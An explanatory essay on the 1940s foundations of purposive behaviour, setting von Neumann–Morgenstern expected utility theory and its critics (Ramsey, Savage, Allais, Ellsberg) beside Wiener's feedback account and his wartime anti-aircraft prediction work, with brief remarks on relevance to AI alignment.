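# Utility and feedback: the two 1940s accounts of purposive behaviour and their place in AI alignment

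## Why purpose needed a new definition in the 1940s

Purposive behaviour is behaviour that an observer can describe as directed to a goal. Examples are a cat chasing a mouse and a person lifting a glass of water to drink. Whether a heating system that holds a house at one temperature also behaves purposively is disputed. Teleology is the explanation of behaviour by its goals, as in "the person lifted the glass *in order to* drink". Everyone explains other people's behaviour this way, but many scientists of the early twentieth century had grown wary of it. In the same decades, economists were giving up the related idea that a number could measure how much a person wants something.

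Two publications of the 1940s revived these ideas in a new form. In January 1943, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tied purpose to the correction of error in a seven-page essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, published the following year, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern looked for an exact description of how an individual tries to maximize utility, and stated conditions under which numbers can represent a person's preferences between gambles.

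### Causes that come too late

Suppose someone asks why the arm holding the glass is moving, and the answer is "in order to drink". The drinking is still a few seconds away, so if the answer names a cause (a "final cause", in the vocabulary that goes back to Aristotle), the cause comes after its effect. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought this was the chief reason for teleology's bad reputation. They also thought that when scientists rejected backward causation, they rejected a useful notion of purpose with it.

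Another difficulty is that the goal may never come about. In 1918 the Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry considered somebody hunting for a pin where there is none. The hunt is real, and orderly enough for a bystander to recognise, but the pin is never found, so finding it cannot cause anything, even backwards in time.

The natural reply is that a wish moves the arm, and the wish comes before the movement. This puts the cause before the effect, but it also places the cause in the mind, which a growing school of psychologists wanted to avoid. In a 1913 lecture at Columbia University, John B. Watson attacked the definition of psychology as the science of mind or consciousness and called for a purely objective, experimental natural science instead. According to *Behaviorism* (1997), later psychologists came to call this lecture the "behaviorist manifesto". A wish is poor evidence for such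 a science because only the person who has it can inspect it. Anyone who wanted to explain conduct by purpose therefore seemed to need either a cause in the future or one that others could not observe.

Some behaviourists refused the choice. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, groups several of them as "purposive behaviourists", including Perry, Edwin Holt and the psychologist Edward Tolman. They held that purpose shows in the behaviour of the whole animal, and that Watson had missed it by looking at single reflexes, an approach Tolman called "muscle twitchism". Holt made the point in 1915 with an imaginary swimming creature. When light hits a sensitive spot on one side of its body, a fin on the other side flaps. With only this reflex, the creature turns in a circle. If it also has a mirror-image spot and fin, each turn exposes the other spot, whose fin then straightens the course, and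 the creature swims to the light. A third reflex, which responds to heat, lets it approach a lamp without burning itself. No single reflex refers to the lamp, but "it swims towards the light" is a true description of the creature, and anyone can check it without asking about its inner life.

Defenders of this idea disagreed about what behaviour had to show before it counted as purposive. In 1916 and 1917, Perry and the Princeton psychologist Howard Warren discussed self-regulating machines such as the thermostat. Warren thought purpose required anticipation as well as regulation. Perry went further and reserved the term "purpose" for creatures that learn, because he thought only an animal that tries several ways of reaching an end and keeps the one that works can have a *means* to that end. Tolman at first identified purpose with the behaviour itself, until a student, Zing-Yang Kuo, objected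 that Tolman was inferring it from the behaviour. Tolman conceded the point but insisted that the inference was still objective. This debate predated the 1943 essay, and Wiener had attended seminars by Perry and Holt at Harvard, though Nahas calls the evidence that they influenced the essay limited and circumstantial.

### Wants without a unit

Utility has an older history, which *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory* (Fishburn, 1988) begins with the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. In 1738 Bernoulli argued that each further coin adds less to a person's well-being than the one before, and that the worth of a gamble is the average of the subjective values of its results. An even chance of winning $21,000 or losing $20,000 pays $500 on average, but most people would refuse it. On Bernoulli's view they are right to refuse, because the loss would take away more value than the win would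 add.

Late nineteenth-century economists, including William Stanley Jevons, Léon Walras and Alfred Marshall, built the theory of consumer demand on this subjective value. They called it utility and regarded it as a quantity in the mind, but nobody had a way to observe it. Moscati argues in *Measuring Utility* that the first of these economists understood measurement as finding a unit and counting how many times it goes into the object, as one does with length, but they never found a unit of utility.

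The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto concluded that economics could do without amounts of utility. Hicks and Allen (1934) worked out this conclusion in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*. Their argument can be illustrated with two goods, such as bread and wine. On a graph with the quantity of bread on one axis and the quantity of wine on the other, every point is a basket of the two goods. An indifference curve joins all the baskets that a person finds equally good. A family of these curves covers the graph, and the person prefers baskets on higher curves to baskets on lower ones. The slope of a curve at any point shows how much wine would just make up for the loss of a little bread. If the person can get more wine than that for the same bread at the shop's prices, they gain by buying less bread and more wine, and they continue until the two rates agree. This explains what people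 buy at given prices without requiring the *amount* of utility in a basket.

The curves can be given any numbers that rise from each curve to the next better one. Hicks and Allen numbered five successive positions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and then 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, and observed that nothing in a person's actual behaviour could give a reason to choose one series over the other. But the two series imply different strengths of preference. In the first, the step from the fourth position to the fifth is the same size as the step from the first to the second, while in the second it is three times as large. If behaviour gives no reason to choose between the series, it also cannot show how much more a person wants one position than another. Economists call this kind of utility ordinal, because only the order of the numbers means anything.

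Ragnar Frisch, Oskar Lange and Franz Alt were in the minority. In the 1920s and 1930s, each tried to axiomatise comparisons of strength of preference, arguing that people make such comparisons all the time. Fishburn illustrates the method with money. Suppose someone says that $40 lies midway, in strength of preference, between nothing and $100. Then $40 gets a utility halfway between the other two, and further questions of the same kind fill in the rest of the scale. As with a thermometer, one can choose the zero and the size of a degree, and those choices fix every other value. Economists now call this cardinal utility. Moscati (2013), in *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis*, shows that the cardinal notion in this sense took shape between 1909 and 1944, while the ordinalists were succeeding, so the history was not a simple move from cardinal to ordinal utility.

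The ordinalists could easily object that the $40 question asks for a report of feeling, which choices between sums of money cannot confirm, since everyone takes $100 over $40 and $40 over nothing. Watson made a very similar complaint about wishes. Critics in both fields accepted only observable behaviour as evidence, and it was unclear how much of the old vocabulary they could keep under that restriction.

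### A drink and a thermostat

Hicks and Allen mentioned risk as one of the subjects where the new logic of choice might be most useful. But a ranking alone is not enough to guide choices involving risk, as a small example shows. A person likes tea better than coffee and coffee better than milk. (*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses these drinks to illustrate the ordinalists' doubt, which is that choosing tea over coffee shows which ranks higher but not whether tea is worth twice as much.) Tea, coffee and milk are the possible *outcomes*, and the ranking is the person's *preference* among them. A café now offers two *actions*. The person can take a coffee, or let the waiter toss a fair coin and get tea if it lands heads and milk if it lands tails.

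The toss is a *lottery*, a prospect that yields each of several outcomes with a stated *probability*, here one half. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome so as to represent the person's preferences, and the *expected utility* of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities. Here are three utility functions that all put tea first and milk last:

| Milk | Coffee | Tea | Expected utility of the toss | Option with the higher expected utility |
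|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Neither |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 | The toss |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | Coffee |

To an ordinalist, the three rows are the same utility function written three ways. But they lead to different choices, because an average depends on the gaps between the numbers as well as on their order. We can also read the table from right to left, using the choice to test the numbers. If the person takes the toss and chooses by expected utility, then the third row is wrong. (The first row survives, since it makes the toss and the coffee equally good.) So a choice between gambles can reveal something about the gaps without any report of feeling. Choosing by expected utility is a large assumption, though. Nothing so far gives a reason why anybody should choose by averages, and von Neumann and Morgenstern had to supply one.

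The other example is a thermostat set to 20 °C. In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener used a house thermostat to illustrate a feedback loop with no human in it. Here, the *state* of the system is the temperature of the room. The *goal* is a room at 20 °C, the *set point* is the figure 20 on the dial, and the *error* is the difference between the set point and the thermometer's reading. The *controller* is the part that turns measurements into corrective action, which here is a switch on the furnace.

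On a winter morning the room is at 17 °C, three degrees below the target. This error closes the switch, and the furnace lights. When the room reaches 20 °C the error is zero and the furnace goes out. Then somebody opens a window, the temperature drops to 18 °C and the furnace lights again. The controller has no information about windows or the weather and needs none, because it responds to the error whatever its cause. This is *negative feedback*, which means using the gap between the actual and the desired state to reduce that gap. Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, describes it as a circle of causes, in which an action has an effect and the measured effect causes the next action.

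Every cause in the circle comes before its effect. The furnace burns because of the current temperature reading and dial setting, not because of the warm room that results half an hour later. The circle can also fail to keep the room at the set temperature. If heat is slow to reach the thermometer, the furnace keeps burning after the room is warm enough, and the temperature overshoots. As the room cools, the furnace also comes back on too late. Wiener warned that a badly designed thermostat can send a house into violent swings of temperature, and compared them to the movements of a patient with an injured cerebellum, whose hand swings past an offered cigarette, then back past it again.

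### What each leaves out

For the drinker, von Neumann and Morgenstern begin with a ranking of everything that might happen and work out which option is best. This requires probabilities but no measurement of the result, because the drinker chooses once and makes no correction if the milk arrives. For the thermostat, Rosenblueth and colleagues begin with a measured gap between how things are and how they should be, and look for whatever makes the gap smaller. With a thermometer to measure that gap, the thermostat can hold a room at 20 °C for years without using probabilities or comparing possible futures.

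Each description leaves out what the other covers in detail. A utility function does not show how or where in the body the drinker reaches a decision, or why the person likes tea. Someone who ranked milk first would fit the theory just as well. The thermostat's mechanism is fully visible, but its description does not include the value of what it does. The error signal cannot be used to determine whether 20 °C is worth the fuel, whether a room three degrees too cold is as bad as one three degrees too warm, or what to do if the householder also wants quiet and the furnace is loud. The householder chose the temperature on the dial, which is why critics from Warren onwards have doubted that the purpose belongs to the machine at all.

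The remaining questions are what each account proves, as distinct from what its examples suggest, and whether the two accounts really differ. A thermostat may be a utility maximiser (an agent that chooses, or can be described as choosing, the option with the highest expected utility) under another description. The answer matters to AI alignment, a field that did not exist in the 1940s and that studies how to make artificial systems pursue what people intend. Its researchers speak of such systems as having goals, and it is worth finding out what they took from the theory of gambles and what from the theory of control.

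## How preferences between gambles become a number to maximise

In many of the games that von Neumann and Morgenstern analysed, a player does best to act at random, like a goalkeeper who sometimes dives left and sometimes right. Comparing two random ways of playing means averaging what the player would get from each, and the averages are useless unless the sizes of the gaps between gains are meaningful. The ordinalists had just argued that they aren't. Von Neumann and Morgenstern tried, in section 3 of their book, to show that they are, using only evidence that an ordinalist would accept.

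### Pricing coffee in chances of tea

In a footnote in their book, von Neumann and Morgenstern describe a person choosing between a cup of coffee and a glass that a 50–50 chance device will fill with tea or milk. They conclude that coffee is nearer in utility to tea than to milk if the person takes the coffee.

That gives only a rough position for coffee. Changing the odds while keeping the same drinks gives a number. Suppose the person refuses the gamble at a 60% chance of tea, accepts it at 80%, and finds it exactly as good as the coffee at 70%. If we give tea a utility of 1 and milk a utility of 0, the gamble at 70% has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so coffee also has a utility of 0.7.

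The utilities of 1 for tea and 0 for milk were arbitrary. Any two numbers will do if tea's is higher, but coffee's must then be seven tenths of the way from milk's to tea's. If milk is 50 and tea is 70, coffee is 64. The table gives the expected utility of five options on both scales. The last column squares the original utilities, which keeps the drinks in the same order but changes the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

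| Option | Tea 1, coffee 0.7, milk 0 | Tea 70, coffee 64, milk 50 | Tea 1, coffee 0.49, milk 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee for certain | 0.7 | 64 | 0.49 |
| 80% tea, otherwise milk | 0.8 | 66 | 0.8 |
| 50% tea, otherwise milk | 0.5 | 60 | 0.5 |
| 40% tea, otherwise milk | 0.4 | 58 | 0.4 |
| 50% coffee, otherwise milk | 0.35 | 57 | 0.245 |

The first two columns rank the five options identically, and they would do so for any other lottery over these drinks. Each new utility is 50 plus 20 times the old one. Since the probabilities in a lottery add up to one, its average utility changes in the same way, so the order of the averages stays the same. Economists call such a change, u′ = au + b with a greater than zero, a positive linear transformation. The squared numbers don't match this person's preferences, because they rank an even chance of tea above the coffee, and this person turned down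 even a 60% chance.

### The comparison with temperature

Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared the state of economics with the early theory of heat. People could always tell that one body felt warmer than another, but for a long time nobody could say by how much. With only "warmer" to go on, any rising numbers would do, as the ordinalists held of utility. Physicists got further by studying how gases expand. The gases singled out a scale on which only the zero and the size of a degree were free, which is why one can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. (Thermodynamics later supplied an absolute zero too.)

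In utility theory, mixing outcomes with stated probabilities narrows the range of admissible scales, as gases did for temperature. Without such mixtures, any series of numbers that rises with preference would be admissible. With them, admissible scales can differ only by a positive linear transformation. Utility has no absolute zero, so it is meaningless to say that tea is some number of times as good as coffee, because the ratio is 1 to 0.7 on one scale and 70 to 64 on the other. Ratios of differences are meaningful because they are the same on every admissible scale. The ratio of the step from milk to coffee to the step from coffee to tea, for example, is always 7 to 3.

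The comparison with heat was partly a plea for patience. Physicists turned out to need two numbers for heat, its quantity and its temperature, and nobody could have guessed this from the feeling of warmth. But scientists trusted the gas scale because different gases gave matching readings, while utility has at least two possible measures, choices between gambles and reports about strength of preference, and these may disagree. The person in the earlier example said that $40 was midway between nothing and $100 in strength of preference. Von Neumann and Morgenstern would ask instead which certain sum is as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and as Fishburn stresses, the answer need not be $40.

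### The axioms

The coffee example quietly assumed that the person chooses by averages. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived this from conditions on preference. They wrote αu + (1 − α)v for the prospect of getting u with probability α and v otherwise, where α lies strictly between 0 and 1, and they sorted their axioms into three groups:

- Complete ordering. Given any two prospects, either one of them is better or they are equally good. If u is better than v and v is better than w, then u is better than w.
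- Ordering and combining. If v is better than u, then any mixture of the two is better than u. If v is worse than u, any mixture is worse than u. And if w ranks between u and v, some mixture of u and v has so little v in it that it stays on u's side of w.
- Algebra of combining. It makes no difference which component one names first. Nor does it matter whether chance operates in two stages or in one: an α chance of a β chance of u, with v otherwise, is the same prospect as an αβ chance of u, with v otherwise.

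Textbooks now usually list four axioms for lotteries p, q and r. Completeness and transitivity together make the preferences a complete ordering. Continuity means that if p is better than q and q is better than r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and another is worse. Independence means that p is better than q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r is better than αq + (1 − α)r, for every r and every α above zero.

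Continuity rules out infinitely good prizes and infinitely bad disasters. Let r be death. If a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to death, there must be some chance of death small enough that they would accept it to get tea instead of coffee. People take this kind of risk when they cross a road to reach a better café. Fishburn regards the axiom as more a concession to the real number system than a demand of rationality, though he grants that it has some common sense.

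Independence is the most important assumption, and *Expected Utility Hypothesis* (Machina, 2008) gives the usual argument for it. Suppose the person prefers coffee to the 50–50 glass. The waiter then says there is a one-in-ten chance that the machine is broken, in which case everybody gets water whatever they ordered. If the machine is broken, the order makes no difference. If it works, the person faces the same choice as before and has the same reason to choose coffee.

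According to HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, the 1944 book had no explicit independence axiom, and the modern list of axioms comes from a 1967 article by N. E. Jensen. But von Neumann and Morgenstern treated equally good prospects as the same object, and Fishburn complains that they did so without warning. If u and v are the same object, replacing u with v in a mixture leaves the mixture unchanged. They had therefore assumed that swapping a prize for an equally good one never makes a lottery better or worse, which is independence for the case of indifference. The French economist Edmond Malinvaud pointed this out in 1952, the year critics began attacking the axiom in earnest.

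### Why the averages appear

Von Neumann and Morgenstern stated the theorem in the 1944 edition and promised to publish the proof in a journal. They instead published it as an appendix to the second edition, in 1947. Machina gives a much shorter proof for a finite list of outcomes, which works well for the drinks example.

Suppose a lottery gives tea with probability 0.2, coffee with probability 0.5 and milk with probability 0.3. Continuity guarantees that some gamble between tea and milk is exactly as good as coffee, and for this person it is the one with a 0.7 chance of tea. Independence means that replacing the coffee with that gamble leaves the lottery as good as before. The lottery now gives only tea or milk, and the chance of tea is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55. The original lottery is therefore as good as a gamble with a 0.55 chance of tea and a 0.45 chance of milk.

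Any other lottery over the three drinks reduces to some chance of tea in the same way. Independence also implies that a larger chance of tea is better, so lotteries can be ranked by comparing those chances. The original lottery's chance, 0.55, is its expected utility, 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0. In general, if outcome *i* has probability *pᵢ* and is as good as a *Uᵢ* chance of the best outcome (with the worst otherwise), the lottery is as good as a Σ*pᵢUᵢ* chance of the best. The person never has to think about averages, because they come from the ordinary rule for multiplying the chances in a two-stage gamble.

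The general proof must cover cases with no best or worst outcome. It fixes the scale using two prospects, then extends it to those outside their range. Let milk be 0 and tea be 1. Suppose hot chocolate is better than tea, and tea is as good as an 80% chance of hot chocolate with milk otherwise. Then 1 = 0.8 × U(hot chocolate), so hot chocolate gets 1.25. If milk is as good as a 20% chance of tea with water otherwise, then 0 = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × U(water), so water gets −0.25. The proof must then show that extending the scale further never gives the same drink two different numbers. Fishburn finds the 1947 proof hard to follow and says that later writers improved it substantially. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) formalises the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step.

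The same reasoning shows why utility has exactly the freedom of a temperature scale. Take any utility function whose averages match this person's choices. Because coffee is as good as a 0.7 chance of tea, the function must satisfy

(U(coffee) − U(milk)) / (U(tea) − U(milk)) = 0.7.

Every admissible function gives the same fraction, so choosing numbers for tea and milk fixes the numbers for coffee and everything else. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by an expected utility satisfies all four axioms.

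### A description of choices

The theorem starts from a complete list of preferences between lotteries and ends with a compact way of writing the list down. It doesn't show that people, or even rational people, carry a quantity in their heads and try to get more of it. The values 0.7 for the coffee and 0.5 for the 50–50 glass come from what the person would take, so they are not the reason the person takes the coffee.

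Machina points out that the utilities of the drinks are fixed up to a positive linear transformation only if one goes on to average them. One could cube every expected utility and rank the lotteries by the cubes. The ranking would be the same, so no choice could reveal whether the person was maximising the average or its cube. Even if the person's choices satisfy all the axioms, they don't prove that any particular quantity is at work inside the person, who may be calculating, following a habit, or copying a sensible friend.

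Caution about money is another case. Suppose somebody finds $40 for certain as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Economists call this willingness to give up $10 of the average gain risk aversion, and the utility function represents it by rising more slowly at higher sums. Bernoulli would have explained the slowing by saying that later dollars add less to well-being. But somebody who values every dollar equally and hates suspense might make the same choices, and would then have the same curve.

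Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked whether people might get some pleasure or pain from the mere act of taking a chance, and whether their axioms had ruled this out. They answered that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". If someone's choices satisfy the axioms, the utility numbers already include any mild taste for gambling, and one cannot speak of a separate "utility of gambling" without contradiction. A strong taste would violate an axiom. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee but would rather toss a coin between them than simply have the tea violates the rule that mixing an option with a worse one makes it worse. They thought the axiom closest to excluding a love of gambling was the one that equates two stages of chance with one, since a gambler may enjoy the extra stage. They kept it because economics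 had no psychology refined enough to do better.

Economists took a while to absorb this. They had only just abandoned numerical utility, seemingly for good, when the new theory brought it back (Quiggin 2002, *Expected utility*). The word "utility" still suggested an amount of satisfaction, and von Neumann and Morgenstern encouraged the confusion by writing about the size of one preference compared with another. Fishburn thinks the confusion took about a decade to clear up, and notes that several writers have wished for a different word.

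### What they set aside

Von Neumann and Morgenstern left timing out of their theory by placing all the events that a person compares at one standard moment, preferably in the near future. This let them avoid preferences between earlier and later events, but it leaves out the value of learning a result early as well as impatience. Suppose two lotteries have the same prizes and odds, and both pay out in two years, but one is drawn tonight and the other in a year. They are identical as lists of probabilities, yet most people with a house to buy would want to know tonight, because they could plan around the result.

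They also made the drastic assumption that everyone taking part knows the physical facts of the situation and can carry out every calculation those facts allow. They noted that if people really knew the full theory of chess, there would be nothing left to play. They called the question of incomplete information too vast and difficult to take up alongside their own, and proposed to treat the two separately.

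Von Neumann and Morgenstern also had doubts about completeness, the assumption that people can always say which of two things they prefer or that the two are equally good. They admitted that it might be more realistic to allow for people who can't. A parent choosing between a job near the children and a more rewarding one farther away may be in this position. The parent isn't indifferent, because a small pay rise for one of the jobs wouldn't settle the matter. They said that a mathematical theory without completeness was possible, but that it would replace the single number with a list of several. They did not develop one, but Robert Aumann published such a theory in 1962.

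### When the other side is thinking too

Despite their theorem, von Neumann and Morgenstern did not think that maximising expected utility was the general form of rational behaviour. Their first chapter contrasts Robinson Crusoe with somebody in a society. Crusoe has an ordinary maximum problem. He can't control the weather, but he can assign probabilities to it and choose the plan with the best average result. In a society, each person's result also depends on what other people do, and they are trying to maximise their own results too. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called this "a peculiar and disconcerting mixture of several conflicting maximum problems". They also mocked the slogan about the greatest good for the greatest number, because one cannot in general maximise two things at once.

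Other people can't be treated like the weather, because they may anticipate any forecast of their behaviour. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's book illustrates this with a story by Arthur Conan Doyle. Sherlock Holmes is on a train to Dover, where he can catch a boat to the Continent, and Professor Moriarty is following to kill him. The only stop on the way is Canterbury, and each man must decide where to get off without knowing what the other will do. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave Moriarty 100 if both get off at the same place, −50 if Holmes reaches Dover while Moriarty waits at Canterbury, and 0 if Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on. Holmes's pay-offs are the same with the signs reversed.

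If Holmes reasons his way to Dover, Moriarty can follow the reasoning and meet him there, and Canterbury is no better. The way out is to choose by lot. If Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 0.6, he averages 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40 against a Holmes who goes to Dover, and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 against a Holmes who gets off at Canterbury. He is sure of an average of 40 whatever Holmes does. Holmes can hold him to 40 by getting off at Canterbury with probability 0.6. (The chance that they meet is 48%.)

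*Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation* (Schmeidler and Wakker, 1990) describes the theorem as a tool for playing games like this one, where a player can construct any lottery over his own moves. The calculation would be meaningless if 100, 0 and −50 recorded only an order of preference. Moriarty maximises the average that he can *guarantee*. He could use expected utility alone to decide where to get off the train if he had fixed probabilities for Holmes's decision, but he has none. The difficulty grows with three or more players, because some of them can combine against the rest, and most of the book deals with those cases.

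### Where the probabilities come from

The odds are known in the café and roulette examples, but not in most decisions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern insisted on treating probability as long-run frequency because they wanted to base utility on something firmer than a person's guess. In a footnote, they added that anyone who disliked this could derive probability and preference together from one set of axioms.

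The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already worked out how to turn preferences between gambles into a number to maximise in *Truth and Probability*, an essay written in 1926 and published posthumously in 1931. The difficulty is that I can infer how likely you think events are from your bets if I know how much you value the prizes, and vice versa, but at the start I know neither.

Ramsey avoided this circularity by using a proposition he called ethically neutral, meaning that you don't care in itself whether it is true. An example might be that the next car to pass has an even number plate. Someone who prefers tea to milk is offered two bets. The first gives tea if the plate is even and milk if it is odd, and the second gives the reverse. If they don't mind which bet they get, they must believe in "even" to degree one half, which Ramsey could establish without assuming any probabilities.

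With that coin he could compare gaps between values. Suppose you are indifferent between a half chance each of *a* and *d* and a half chance each of *b* and *c*. Then *a* + *d* = *b* + *c* in value, so the gap from *b* up to *a* equals the gap from *d* up to *c*. Enough such comparisons give a scale of utility, which he could then use to measure belief in anything else. If tea is 1, coffee 0.7 and milk 0, and you find coffee for certain as good as "tea if it rains this afternoon, milk if it doesn't", your degree of belief in rain is 0.7. Ramsey showed that degrees of belief measured this way obey the laws of probability. He added that a cunning bettor could make someone whose beliefs broke those laws lose money whatever happened, an idea also used in the coherence arguments about AI.

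Ramsey only sketched his theory. The statistician Leonard Savage, who also took part in the Macy meetings on feedback, published a full version in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. Fishburn writes that, as far as he knows, it was the first complete theory of its kind, and that some still consider it the best.

Savage started with *states* of the world, which settle everything the person is unsure about, and *consequences*. An *act* assigns a consequence to each state. He set out seven postulates about preferences between acts. The best known is the sure-thing principle: when two acts have the same consequences in some states, those states should not affect the choice between them. Other postulates require that the value of a consequence not depend on the state in which it occurs, and that changing the prize not alter which of two events a person would rather bet on. A person whose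 preferences satisfy all seven postulates chooses as if maximising expected utility, with a utility function fixed up to a positive linear transformation and a unique assignment of probabilities. One of the main steps in the proof is to derive probabilities from preferences between bets, so that acts can be treated as lotteries and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies.

Schmeidler and Wakker illustrate the outcome with a market vendor who can order 50 ice creams at $1 each and sell them at $2. The vendor sells them all in good weather, making $50, and sells none in bad weather, losing $50. If *p* is the vendor's own probability of good weather, the vendor should order when *p*U($50) + (1 − *p*)U(−$50) is greater than U($0). If the utility is 1 for the gain, 0 for doing nothing and −2 for the loss, the vendor should order when *p* is above two thirds.

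Savage's theory requires a person to rank every conceivable act, including those nobody can perform. A problem with four consequences and eight states has 4⁸ = 65,536 conceivable acts, so if only three are available, the person must still rank the other 65,533. His postulates in fact require infinitely many states. The probabilities are also unique only if each consequence is assumed to have the same value in every state. If someone enjoys hot tea more when it rains, choosing a bet that gives them tea in the rain will look like confidence that it will rain.

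Some combinations of choices are inconsistent with any set of probabilities. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, as if red were more likely, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", as if black were more likely. They seem to prefer known odds, which Savage's theory does not take into account.

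### Allais's two choices

The most famous objection needs no unknown odds. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between two options:

- A: 100 million francs for certain.
- B: a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

And then between two more:

- C: an 11% chance of 100 million, otherwise nothing.
- D: a 10% chance of 500 million, otherwise nothing.

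Many people choose A over B and D over C. A guarantees a fortune, while the chances of winning in C and D are so similar that the bigger prize seems the better choice. But no utility function allows both choices. Set the utility of nothing at 0 and of 500 million at 1, and call the utility of 100 million *x*. Preferring A to B means that *x* is greater than 0.10 + 0.89*x*, so 0.11*x* is greater than 0.10. But preferring D to C means that 0.11*x* is less than 0.10.

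Savage chose the dollar equivalents of A and D when he first met the problem, and he admitted in his book that he still found them attractive. He then rewrote the options as a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets. Prizes are in millions of francs.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

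If one of the last 89 tickets comes up, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. On the first eleven tickets, A is the same as C and B is the same as D. So by the sure-thing principle, or by independence, anyone who chooses A over B should choose C over D. Savage asked himself which he wanted on those eleven tickets, decided for the certain prize, and changed his second answer from D to C. He said he had corrected an error, and compared it to that of a man who is buying a car for $2,134.56 and is tempted to add a radio, for a total of $2,228.41, because the difference looks trifling. The man then reflects that if he already owned the car, he would not spend $93.85 on a radio.

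Allais saw no error to correct. He thought a reasonable person could judge each lottery as a whole, and that the last 89 tickets matter because they make A certain to pay and leave C unlikely to. Moving from A to B changes the odds in the same way as moving from C to D: eleven percentage points leave the middle prize, with ten going to the top prize and one to the bottom. Under expected utility theory, both changes must therefore have the same value, but Allais denied that a rational person must value them equally.

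The axioms describe people's actual choices poorly. Fishburn reports numerous studies in which considered judgments violate them in systematic and predictable ways, and Schmeidler and Wakker say that experiments have found violations of most of them. Savage could accept this because he offered his postulates as a standard for checking one's own choices, which people can fail to meet just as they make mistakes in arithmetic. But this defence works only if people who see the table agree that they made a mistake. Savage agreed that he had made one, while Allais already knew the argument and still did not consider such choices mistaken.

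One can try to save both of them by describing the outcomes in more detail. Getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed 100 million feels worse than getting nothing from a gamble that would probably have failed anyway. If these are different outcomes with different utilities, the person who picks A and D has broken no axiom. But the same method can excuse any pair of choices. Before the axioms can rule anything out, somebody has to decide, without help from the axioms, which differences between outcomes a person may reasonably care about.

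## How correcting an error came to count as purpose

Wiener too had to decide which differences between outcomes mattered when he was trying to improve the aim of anti-aircraft guns during the war. That work led him and Bigelow to their theory of purpose.

### Where the plane will be in twenty seconds

A heavy anti-aircraft shell took about twenty seconds to reach a bomber at long range, so the gunners had to aim at where the plane would be by then. The simplest way to predict this was to measure the plane's position and velocity and assume it would fly on in a straight line. But rough air and the pilot's corrections pushed planes off their line, and the people tracking them made mistakes. If they got the velocity wrong by 5 yards a second, the shell arrived 100 yards from the plane.

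Wiener (1942), in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, reported that his first circuits predicted straight flight very well but overshot enormously whenever the plane changed course. Less responsive circuits overshot less but predicted badly. Wiener concluded that he needed the best compromise between accuracy and stability, and that he couldn't find it without a numerical measure of how far a predictor falls short of perfection.

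Wiener chose to measure a predictor by its *mean-square error*, which is the squared distance between the predicted and actual positions, averaged over time. The best predictor has the smallest average. The number of hits was the more obvious measure, since the army wanted hits, but counting them requires deciding how close a burst must be to count as a hit, and whole numbers are awkward to maximise or minimise with calculus.

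Wiener knew that mean-square error had serious faults as a measure. He assumed that a burst within 40 yards would destroy the plane and that one over 100 yards away was wasted, so there was nothing to gain by cutting a miss from a mile to half a mile, or from 20 yards to 15. (The committee that circulated his report thought he had overstated this, because British figures showed some damaging bursts more than 400 feet from the target.) If one predictor misses by 45 yards with each of four shells, and another misses by 10 yards three times and by 200 yards once, their mean-square errors are 2,025 and 10,075. The first predictor scores better on Wiener's measure, even though it puts no shells within 40 yards of the plane and the second puts three there.

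To design the predictor, Wiener calculated from recorded flights how closely a plane's movement in one second was related to its movement one second later, two seconds later and so on. He could then weight each reading from the past ten seconds so that the weighted sum predicted the plane's position twenty seconds ahead with the smallest mean square error. About a year before Wiener, the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had studied the smallest error possible with such a sum, as Wiener acknowledged in *Comprehensive View of Prediction Theory*.

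So the project that gave rise to cybernetics centred on an optimisation problem, minimising the mean-square error. This error is a cost function, and engineers later built the theory of optimal control around such functions. But Wiener did the minimising himself, in advance, and the predictor he tested on recorded flights only multiplied past readings by fixed weights and added them up.

The rival method was much cruder. It extended the plane's path in a straight line, adding twice the distance covered in the last ten seconds to the present position. Wiener compared the two methods on two flights recorded at Camp Davis in North Carolina, counting a hit whenever the prediction came within 40 yards. On the first flight, which had supplied the data for his weights, his method scored 43 hits and the straight line 41. On the second, his scored 48 and the straight line 53. In January 1943 he reported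 another attempt, in which he used data from both flights to correct the sideways errors of a straight-line predictor. This scored 72 hits in all, against 77 for the ten-second straight line on its own.

Wiener advised against building the device. He thought the main trouble was that twenty seconds gives a plane plenty of opportunity to change its flight. He also thought existing equipment was already closer to the best possible than he had expected. A proper design would need data from tens or even hundreds of flights, and any great improvement would come too late for the war.

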